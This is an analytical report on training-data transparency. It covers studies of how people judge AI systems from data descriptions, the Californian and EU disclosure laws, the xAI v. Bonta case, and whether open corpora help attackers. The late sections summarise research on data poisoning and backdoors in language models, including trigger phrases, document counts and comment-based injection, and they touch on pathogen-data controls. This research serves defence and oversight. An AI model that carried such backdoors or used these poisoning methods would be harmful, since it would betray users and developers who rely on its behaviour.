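The same research group found a similar effect with diversity. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, participants expected a fairer system and trusted it more when they saw signs that the training data or the people who labelled it were racially diverse. This seems to conflict with the later finding that people overlook race in training photographs, but the results may differ because a sign of diversity draws attention to race, while a set of photographs leaves people to work out for themselves that race matters.

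None of this measures understanding. Suppose a system classifies 90% of white faces and 50% of Black faces correctly. A user who expects 70% for both is off by 20 points for each group. After reading a reassuring description of the data, she expects 90% for both. She is now right about white faces but off by 40 points for Black faces, so her average error is still 20 points, even though she trusts the system much more. If she had learned the true figures instead, her expectations would have been exactly right, but their average would have stayed at 70%.

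No AI had classified the faces in Chen and Sundar's experiment, as they told participants afterwards. A few photographs and labels were enough to change people's trust in a system that didn't exist. In Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, Sundar says he wants designs that inform users and make them think, instead of persuading them to "blindly trust" a system.

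### Descriptions in place of raw data

A developer can also describe the data to users. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) was an early test of this. Twenty-seven people, ten of them with no background in computing or engineering, read descriptions of the data for four imaginary systems. The descriptions used questions and answers to explain how the developers had collected the data, whom it covered, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. Those for a bail system and a facial expression system contained warning signs, such as small samples and uneven numbers of men and women, while those for a university admissions system and a speech system showed fairly balanced data.

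People trusted the systems with balanced data more and rated them as fairer. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median score was 31 for those systems and 26.5 for the others. Beginners' scores didn't differ significantly from experts'. This is a better result than Chen, Jang and Sundar's, but the task was easier because the descriptions included charts of the imbalances and listed known problems. Even so, median trust in the systems with warning signs was above 24, the middle of the scale.

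Five of the 27 participants said they trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation. The other 22 said their trust depended on what the explanation contained. If many people react like those five, a developer could gain their trust by publishing data they never read. Six participants thought descriptions of the data weren't enough to judge fairness, and three of these, all experts, wanted to know how the system reached its decisions. The study relied on what participants said about imaginary systems and did not test whether they could predict what a system would do.

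Anik and Bunt later tried to measure understanding more directly by asking people to criticise a system. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), 39 people assessed an automated hiring system after reading about its data. Their accuracy varied with whether the data was described in a story or in a list of questions and answers. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), 32 people read either short or detailed descriptions. The detailed descriptions took more mental effort, but people preferred them, trusted the systems more and felt they understood the systems better. Anik and Bunt concluded that designers should provide detailed descriptions.

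Anik and Bunt were more cautious in another paper about the same experiment, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026). Participants had read some parts of the detailed descriptions and skipped others, perhaps choosing parts that supported their first impressions. They may have believed that they understood the system in more detail than they did, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth (*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations*, 2025). Anik and Bunt could not rule this out because the participants' criticisms were hard to mark as right or wrong, since different people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same description. The cautious reading seems better supported, because feeling informed is weak evidence that someone is informed.

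Facts about data can also lead people to excuse a system's faults. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 85 people, recruited partly through a computing department and data science groups, so many probably had technical training. One question described a cancer detector for two races. A model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants rated the fairness of a combined system that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the gap. People tended to rate keeping the gap as fairer when the separate models performed differently, especially when the race with less data did worse. But patients of Race B would still get worse diagnoses, and collecting more data might have prevented this. Tong and colleagues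 also report that people found gaps less acceptable when they blamed imbalanced data collection, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

People without technical training do better with a tool designed for judging fairness. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers, and most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success. The researchers still want such tools to check users' understanding before anyone uses them to make an important decision.

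### People and tracing tools

OLMoTrace, which matches a chatbot's words to its training documents, comes closest to being a tool for ordinary users of large models. Liu and colleagues say it can help users understand a model's behaviour, but they evaluated it by rating the documents' relevance and did not test what users learned from them.

Recent experiments with people concern a different kind of tracing, in which software links an answer to documents that the model consulted while writing it. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a study in which people tried two ways of asking questions about academic papers and were surveyed about their trust before and after. *Trust Me on This* (2026) reports an experiment on how explanations affect trust in such answers, with 21 online workers who had passed a screening test. As a check, the workers picked from a list the topics that each answer covered, and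 they were right in 425 of 600 cases. The researchers considered this good, but even these screened readers were wrong about what an answer covered in almost three cases out of ten, and judging whether a training document explains an answer is harder.

Demand for explanations based on training data may also be limited. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* reports interviews with ten practitioners, none of whom used tools for estimating which training examples shaped a result, mostly because they didn't know about them. End users were open to such explanations but did not prioritize them.

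### From a few faces to trillions of tokens

Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants could take in a handful of photographs at a glance, but nobody can do that with trillions of tokens, so someone has to choose what to show. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* points out that people can't interpret thousands of influential documents, and that earlier evaluations have largely ignored how to pick a few. The choice can determine what a user concludes. For example, ten documents that give the right dose of a drug would reassure her, even if 40 others give a wrong one.

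Patterns in text are also fainter. In some versions of the photographs, every unhappy face was Black. In C4, by contrast, Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% of those near "Arab". For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size with a standard statistical test, a reader would need a random sample of n such words for each group, where

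n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.732 × 0.268 + 0.657 × 0.343) / (0.732 − 0.657)² ≈ 590

Nobody would notice this from a few pages, but a user who reads the two percentages can see the gap immediately. Anik and Bunt's participants did respond to charts and figures. The results on photographs are therefore a good reason to doubt that people can judge a corpus from samples, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can use a well-chosen count.

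Even a user who had the right count would have to know what it implies for the model. This is fairly easy to explain for a model that only recognizes emotions. For a chatbot, lay users' lack of training is only part of the problem, because even specialists can misjudge the implications, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the effect of false biology papers.

### Reading the data on other people's behalf

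A supporter of open data can reply that ordinary users don't need to read any of it to benefit, just as most people benefit from drinking water tests that others carry out. Anik and Bunt suggested in 2021 that journalists could be an audience for explanations of training data, since they already report on automated systems for the public.

Past audits support this reply. Thiel searched LAION-5B for abuse images, so the people in them did not have to, and outside researchers found test questions in Olmo 3's data that Ai2 had missed. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) examines the kind of data that Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants misjudged.

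Specialists can use tracing tools more carefully than most users would. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined whether OLMo 2 copied its moral judgements from its training text. A search of that text for the model's answers in several languages found little word-for-word overlap, mostly in the reasoning around a judgement rather than in the judgement itself. This is decent evidence against direct copying, though the model could have learned the same judgements from text with different wording.

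If the public relies on intermediaries, it has to trust them instead of the developer. Open data make this safer, because a second auditor can check the first. People with different stakes can also examine the data themselves. Black participants noticed a bias that most white participants missed, so an audit team drawn from one group may overlook things that matter to another.

The stronger objection is that intermediaries could often do without the data. If people are persuaded mainly by a system's mistakes, a journalist can find them by testing the finished model. Such tests are usually better evidence of whether a chatbot treats groups differently, if the journalist reports how often it fails and not just a few striking examples. But they can't show whose résumés a company collected, and they are a poor way to find out whether the training data caused a fault or how to fix it.

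Developers can also help users without showing them any data. Penn State describes an experiment, co-authored by Sundar, in which an image generator coached people to write more inclusive prompts. The coaching made them more aware of bias, but they enjoyed using the generator less. It also made them more confident that they could adjust their trust to suit the system, though this again does not prove that their judgement improved.

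## What disclosure laws give users and regulators

Independent auditors can read training data on the public's behalf only if the developer gives them access, and most developers don't. California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of the data, but not the data itself. These laws cover closed models as well as open ones, and for many leading models a summary is the most that outsiders get.

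### What California and the European Union require

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their own website. The requirement covers free systems and any system released since 2022, and it applies again before every substantial update. Some systems built only for security, aircraft operation or national defence are exempt.

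The summary has to cover twelve points. The developer must name the sources or owners of the datasets and explain how the data serve the system's purpose. It must describe the types of data and give the number of items, which can be a range. It must say whether the data include copyrighted or similarly protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it bought or licensed any of the datasets. It must also explain any cleaning, give the dates when it collected the data and first used them, and disclose any use of synthetic data.

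It is unclear how much detail developers must disclose. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own. Legislators first proposed a "description of each dataset", which ECJ Law calls more burdensome, before settling on the looser wording. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, expects the state to enforce the law through its general unfair competition statute.

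The European rule, in Article 53 of the AI Act, is stricter as written. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content by the day of release. Providers of older models have until August 2027. All providers must use a template, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They give the amounts of text, images, audio and video in broad ranges and list every large public dataset they used. If they collected web pages themselves, they must name their crawlers (the programs that fetch the pages), give the dates, and list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for less detail about some sources.

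### What the Commission can demand in private

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act requires providers not only to publish the summary but also to keep technical documentation that explains where their training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases. The Commission's AI Office can ask for this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, the office can examine the model itself and bring in independent experts. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers of most open-source models don't have to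 keep this documentation, but they must still publish the summary.

The Act gives the Commission no explicit right to a copy of the training data. The Commission might be able to obtain one through a request for other necessary information, but that is untested, and it does not seem eager to try. A law firm writes on Mondaq that the Commission will not audit the content of training data, although it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of scientists.

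The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and their respect for copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The answers go to the Commission, so outsiders can't tell how much it has learned about any developer's data.

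### One summary and three questions

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. A novelist might read it to find out whether OpenAI trained the model on her book. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated editions, and OpenAI does not say which editions it used. Even if the novelist found her website in one of them, she could not tell whether OpenAI trained the model on it, because OpenAI filtered the pages and does not describe the filters in enough detail.

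The template calls for the names of the main domains, but OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". Even a complete answer might not help a novelist much. If a crawler visited 40 million domains, the list would include the 4 million that supplied the most content, and her own site would probably be among the other 36 million. A pirated copy of her book could be on a large document-sharing site, but the site's name would not show that.

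She does learn that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot and that she can tell it not to crawl her site in future. She also learns that OpenAI may train on her ChatGPT conversations unless she opts out.

A researcher might want to use the summary to explain a behaviour. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and different training data could be one reason. But there may be no summary of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a continuing review by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists it as missing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which covers an earlier model, is almost word for word the same as Astra's. So is its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), apart from dates, a smaller range for video and the models that produced the synthetic data. Because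 the three summaries are so similar, they can't explain why one of the models behaves differently.

The ranges are also too wide to help much. OpenAI ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for all three models, and the Swiss model Apertus, trained on 15 trillion, would fall in the same range. The next range down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one.

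The entry on synthetic data is more promising. Gisler and colleagues suggested recording which model produced each dataset, because hidden traits might pass from one model to another. OpenAI discloses that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of Astra's data, so anyone who found a hidden trait in GPT-5.5 would have a reason to test Astra for it. However, OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name, and it doesn't say how much data any of the models generated.

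A regulator can see just by reading the summary that OpenAI gave categories of website where the template asks for names. Website owners can use their server records to check OpenAI's claim that GPTBot obeys instructions to stay away. But OpenAI writes only that its measures against illegal content "may include" several kinds of filter, which would be true even if it had used none of them.

Outsiders can't check some of what companies disclose, such as the dates when they collected data. OpenAI writes that it collected web pages for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013, although it was founded in December 2015. For GPT-5.5, it gives a starting date of about 2018. The company may now be counting the dates of old pages that someone else had collected, but only its internal records could confirm this.

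OpenAI's disclosure for California, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is vaguer still. It covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs, so nobody could use it to tell one OpenAI model from another. OpenAI gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and states that the data "may be protected by copyright" and "may include personal information".

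### How developers have complied

For a year after the European duty began, the Commission could not enforce it, and the leading developers mostly ignored it. The policy organisation Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI had described the data for GPT-5 in one sentence of a technical document, and that Google and Mistral had done little more for their new models. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries to assess by January, none from a leading laboratory. Four passed, and Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. They concluded that if small open-source teams could publish adequate summaries, rich companies could too.

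The threat of fines quickly changed this. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the company released the model in the EU. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39 summaries by 7 August, and the lab had found 80 by early December.

The quality of the summaries has improved much less. The lab grades each one from A+ to F for transparency (how clear and complete it is) and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their legal rights. The table shows some of the 64 models or model families it had graded by early December.

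| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In August, AIAL reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which edition. The summaries were also hard to find, because each company chooses where to publish its own and, as Maynard notes, nobody keeps a central register.

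The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't. That number is less certain because the analysis is preliminary and one summary can sometimes cover several models. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol builds on GPT-5.6 Luna, Luna's published summary might be enough for both.

Apertus's training-data summary gets some of the best grades, but outsiders can already rebuild the data with the developers' scripts. They most need summaries for models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, whose summaries are some of the less useful ones.

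Broader measurements also suggest that disclosure has been getting worse. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, reported in December 2025 that training data remained among the most opaque subjects. Islam and Zaman's October 2026 audit checked 41 releases against 24 requirements taken from this index. The releases met 8.9 requirements on average, but this figure is misleading because they form two separate groups. The 27 with open weights alone scored between 1 and 10, averaging 5.2, while the 14 whose developers also published the data or a way to rebuild it scored between 14 and 18. Part of this gap exists because access to the data counts towards the score.

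They also compared each release with the one before it in the same family. In 24 such comparisons, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 5, then 4, then 3. In its report on the first Llama model, Meta named its data sources and said how heavily it drew on each, but its later reports give only broader categories. Olmo 3 scored 17, the same as OLMo 2, but it gained credit on three points and lost it on three others.

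The downward trend may partly reflect how developers write their reports. Islam and Zaman credited a new release for older documentation only if the developer said it still applied, so a company that changed nothing but didn't say so would lose points. They also left out closed models, so we can't tell from their figures whether the two laws have made companies like OpenAI and Anthropic more open.

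### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before California's law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public.

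xAI makes three constitutional claims. It argues that the state would be taking its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets, that the state can't compel it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and that the law is too vague. Popular AI summarises the arguments on appeal. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, like other disclosures to consumers, and so face an easier test. It argues that the information helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal.

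Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but it needed to show that it was likely to win. He also criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

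xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Several groups filed briefs on the state's side in July. One was a free speech organisation, which argues in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should go easier on laws that give the public accurate information about products. A group of AI researchers and policy organisations made the case for looking at the data. Undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions, they wrote, and these "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

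The researchers are right about that, as the abuse images in LAION-5B and the logic puzzles in Olmo 3's data show. But no one would have found either from a summary stating that the data "may include personal information."

The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends, a fair question because almost any fact about a product could interest some consumer. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and the lower court has paused its proceedings until the appeals court rules.

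The words "high-level" create a problem for both sides. xAI's trade secret claim is strong only if companies must disclose real detail, and the claim is hard to judge because xAI refuses to say which secrets are at risk. California defends the law as undemanding, but the less companies must disclose, the less consumers learn. If OpenAI's five paragraphs are enough to comply, the law puts very few secrets at risk and gives people almost no information for comparing systems.

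### How much of a training corpus is a trade secret?

Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) explains that under European law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Open Future argues that a dataset anyone can download does not meet the first condition. It adds that a summary doesn't let a competitor rebuild the data, and that lawmakers can require companies to disclose even a real trade secret if the public interest is strong enough.

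A year later the organisation went further, arguing that the big developers all train on much the same public material, so full lists of their web domains would be nearly identical and reveal no meaningful secrets.

This is persuasive about the names of websites but not about everything a developer might have to disclose. C4 and FineWeb-Edu both come from Common Crawl, yet a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on a school science test than one of the same size trained on C4. A company that finds a better way to choose pages from a public archive has information its competitors would pay for. That information would also be very useful to researchers, since Dodge and colleagues traced the loss of African American English from C4 to one of its filters. The interests of developers and researchers therefore conflict over the disclosure of filters and proportions.

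Fear of being sued also gives companies a reason to keep their training data secret. That fear is understandable, but it has little to do with protecting trade secrets from competitors. Copyright owners are suing several companies, and *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that these lawsuits give companies an incentive to be vague about their data. In December 2025, an OpenAI lawyer asked California's legislators not to require companies to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

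### Reasons, and access in confidence

Orr's main objection is that even a detailed list of contents would not make companies accountable. People would learn what is in a dataset, but not why someone put it there or how to challenge the decision. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose which pages their crawlers fetch first, and earlier research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-connected English-language institutions. Developers build datasets through a series of improvised choices, and Orr complains that they later document these choices as if nothing could have gone differently.

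He is right that reasons matter for deciding who is to blame. A company that removed a dialect by accident is less to blame than one that noticed the problem and chose not to fix it. But people can find and correct a harm without knowing anyone's reasons. Dodge and colleagues needed only the pages from before and after the filter. Orr's complaint about neat stories is also an argument against requiring companies to publish their reasons, because they would probably write more such stories. Internal messages and records of rejected options would be better evidence, but companies are unlikely to publish them.

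This is one argument for letting regulators and approved researchers inspect the data in confidence. Doing so would also answer most of the trade-secret objection, because competitors would not see the data. The EU's Digital Services Act already offers a model, since it lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act has no such scheme for training data, although its scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

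A developer could keep a searchable index of its training data on its own machines and let inspectors search it there, so they would not need to take the data away. An Infini-gram index of 10 trillion tokens would take up about 70 terabytes. Inspectors could find out whether the text includes a particular novel or set of test questions. Alibaba could have settled the argument about Qwen's mathematics scores in this way without publishing the data. A dishonest developer might supply an incomplete index, but inspectors could test for that by searching for long passages that the model reproduces word for word. If the index didn't contain them, the developer would have to explain why.

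If only government inspectors could see the training data, everyone else would have to trust them and couldn't repeat their work or use the data for their own experiments. Far fewer people would also be examining the data. Inspectors with limited time would probably start with illegal material and copyright, and might never have searched Olmo 3's data for a set of logic puzzles.

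## Whether open training data help attackers

The laws in California and the EU let developers keep the data themselves private, and some developers cite safety as a reason to do so. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave no details of how it had built GPT-4's dataset, or of the model's size, architecture or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It did not explain how disclosing any of these details could cause harm, or how much of its decision was due to competition.

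Google's staff had similar worries. Iulia Turc, a former engineer at Google Research, told the researcher Ben Cottier in 2022 that Google had not released its language model LaMDA mainly because of ethical concerns. Her managers feared that malicious people would get hold of such models. That is a reason to withhold the model, but to justify withholding the data, a developer would have to show that a published corpus lets attackers do something they couldn't do without it.

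### Poisoning

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what a model does. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors because they don't include the trigger.

Publishing training data clearly helps with one kind of attack. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets released as lists of links. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images again, and by then some of the domains have expired. An attacker who buys those domains can choose what later users download from them. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Altering just 1,000 images in the researchers' own copy changed a model's label for a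 chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

An attacker needs the published list of links to know which lapsed web addresses to buy, but the weakness comes from publishing links without the images. If the dataset's makers released full copies, nobody would need to download images from those addresses. They usually don't, because copies are expensive to host and raise privacy and copyright problems.

A cheaper remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash (an exact fingerprint) of each image, so that users can reject replacements. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. Three others, released after the researchers made their findings public, had none. Checking hashes can also exclude harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would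 have discarded 1.8 million images, most of them probably harmless, since websites often resize or re-encode pictures.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had carried out this attack on either of two datasets, and found none.

Attackers who target text need much less information. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. Instead, 250 documents were enough at every size to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, though 100 were too few. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens,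 so for the largest model their share of the data was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

If the number of documents hardly depends on the rest of the corpus, an attacker has little to gain from seeing it.

Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more dangerous backdoor survived post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. The study assumed an attacker who did not know what else was in the data.

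Attackers also need a way to get their text into a corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through public comments on web pages. The researchers simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, using the filters that Ai2 published with Olmo 3. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. For a page chosen at random, the chance of success is therefore

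0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this.

By these figures, an attacker who knew the published filters well enough to get every document past them would need about 10,000 pages instead of 190,000. The real saving would be smaller, because the filters judge whole documents and the attacker writes only a comment. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could refine their text using the sources and filters that developers of open-data models reveal, but they write that how much this would help "remains to be analyzed". They expect the danger to be greater in languages with less text online, where the same effort would affect a larger share of the data.

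Planted text doesn't always have a lasting effect. When 0.1% of the training text consisted of statements favouring one company over its rival, a model of 1.3 billion parameters preferred that company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean text. Fine-tuning both models on clean conversations reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu's backdoor was stronger in larger models. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations train a model to compare products but seldom contain a backdoor's trigger.

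Open training data are more useful to defenders than to attackers. Souly and colleagues justify their decision to publish on the grounds that the attacker has to act first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset. Unless the data are open, only the developer can try this. A random sample small enough to read would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents among a billion, but if someone notices that a phrase makes a model misbehave, an index like Infini-gram can quickly find every document containing that phrase.

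Filtering the training data won't stop every attack. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose with triggers that also occur in harmless text, which makes it hard to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also warns that poisoning can survive data-level defences.

Researchers also need open models to study the problem. In some experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model from its halfway point. They could do this because its developers had published the code and checkpoints.

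Attribution methods, which estimate which documents shaped a behaviour, might help attackers more than the raw text does. Matlin and colleagues warn that tracing a model's abilities to their sources in the training data could guide targeted poisoning as well as safety audits. This is plausible, but they report no experiment on it, and existing methods are poor at identifying individual documents. For now, poisoners seem to gain little from a published corpus unless it consists of links without hashes, while outside defenders can't search the training data unless it is published.

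### Private and illegal material

Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's name and phone number. If the training data are public, she can search them to find out whether the model memorised the number or made it up, which she would have to rely on the developer to tell her if the data were private. But a stalker can run the same search and get the number without using the chatbot.

Much of the material in open training data that could help attackers is already on the open web, where search engines can find it. A published corpus helps them most when the original page is gone. If a woman gets a page listing her number taken down, the number remains in every downloaded copy of the corpus. Datasets that link to images instead of including them reduce this problem, because people who download them later can't get images that have since disappeared from the web.

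Distributing full copies of a dataset prevents poisoning by attackers who replace images through lapsed web addresses, but it also preserves things that people have deleted. Distributing links with hashes is a reasonable compromise, since users can detect replaced images and deleted ones stay deleted. However, the dataset then shrinks every year, so researchers who download it later can't fully reconstruct what a model learned from.

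A list of links can also lead people to illegal images, so when LAION removed such links from its list, it removed many others with them to hide which ones were illegal. But keeping the list private would have left the images on the web and in the training data of any model that used them.

There are no measurements of how often people misuse corpora in this way. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Thiel studied whether anyone had used the datasets to find personal or illegal material. The exposure itself is well documented, and it may harm someone whose passport is in a public dataset even without misuse.

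### Dangerous biology

A web corpus gives a would-be bioweapon maker little that a search engine doesn't, because its pages came from the web. Laboratory data, by contrast, may never have been online, and specialised models can learn things from them that no person could learn by reading.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for newly created data about pathogens. The lowest level has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data, while the highest covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. At a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of controlling such data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they endorsed a framework,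 which may overstate their agreement on the details.

The best evidence for restrictions comes from models whose developers left some data out. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins, and the developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting other such sequences. The data therefore measurably affect what these models can do, but the tests don't show how much better predictions would help someone build a weapon.

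The fine-tuning result also shows that people who have the missing data can restore the ability. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering the data for protein models works and does little other damage, but that fine-tuning can sometimes undo it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted fine-tuning for longer. When a filter is easy to undo, access to the data it removed matters more. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling this small part of the data could make it safer to release models' parameters openly.

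They admit that their levels rest on assumptions that researchers still need to test. They give the strictest protection to data that link a virus's genes to its effects, but some models already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will spread or survive. If such predictions keep improving, restricting the data that link genes to effects will achieve less.

Reviews also recommend leaving some material out of training corpora. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests checking where data came from and excluding restricted pathogen sequences. But a developer that publishes a corpus filtered this way may reveal what it removed. If it also publishes the unfiltered pool, anyone can compare the two, much as Dodge and colleagues did when they rebuilt C4 without its word filter. Even if it doesn't, the original crawl may be public, and someone who repeated the other processing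 steps could work out what is missing.

Such a list would be more useful to an attacker if the filter were more precise. At the rate O'Brien and colleagues reported, their word list would remove about 84 million documents from a corpus of a billion, many of them about ordinary biology. A more precise filter leaves the model with more harmless knowledge, but it also gives anyone who compares the two versions a shorter list with a higher share of dangerous documents.

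Developers could remove extra documents to hide which ones the filter targeted, as LAION did, or filter the pool before publishing it. Either would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the filter had also removed something valuable. There is no measured evidence that anyone has used a filtered corpus to find dangerous material, or that doing so would be quicker than an ordinary search.

### Copying a model

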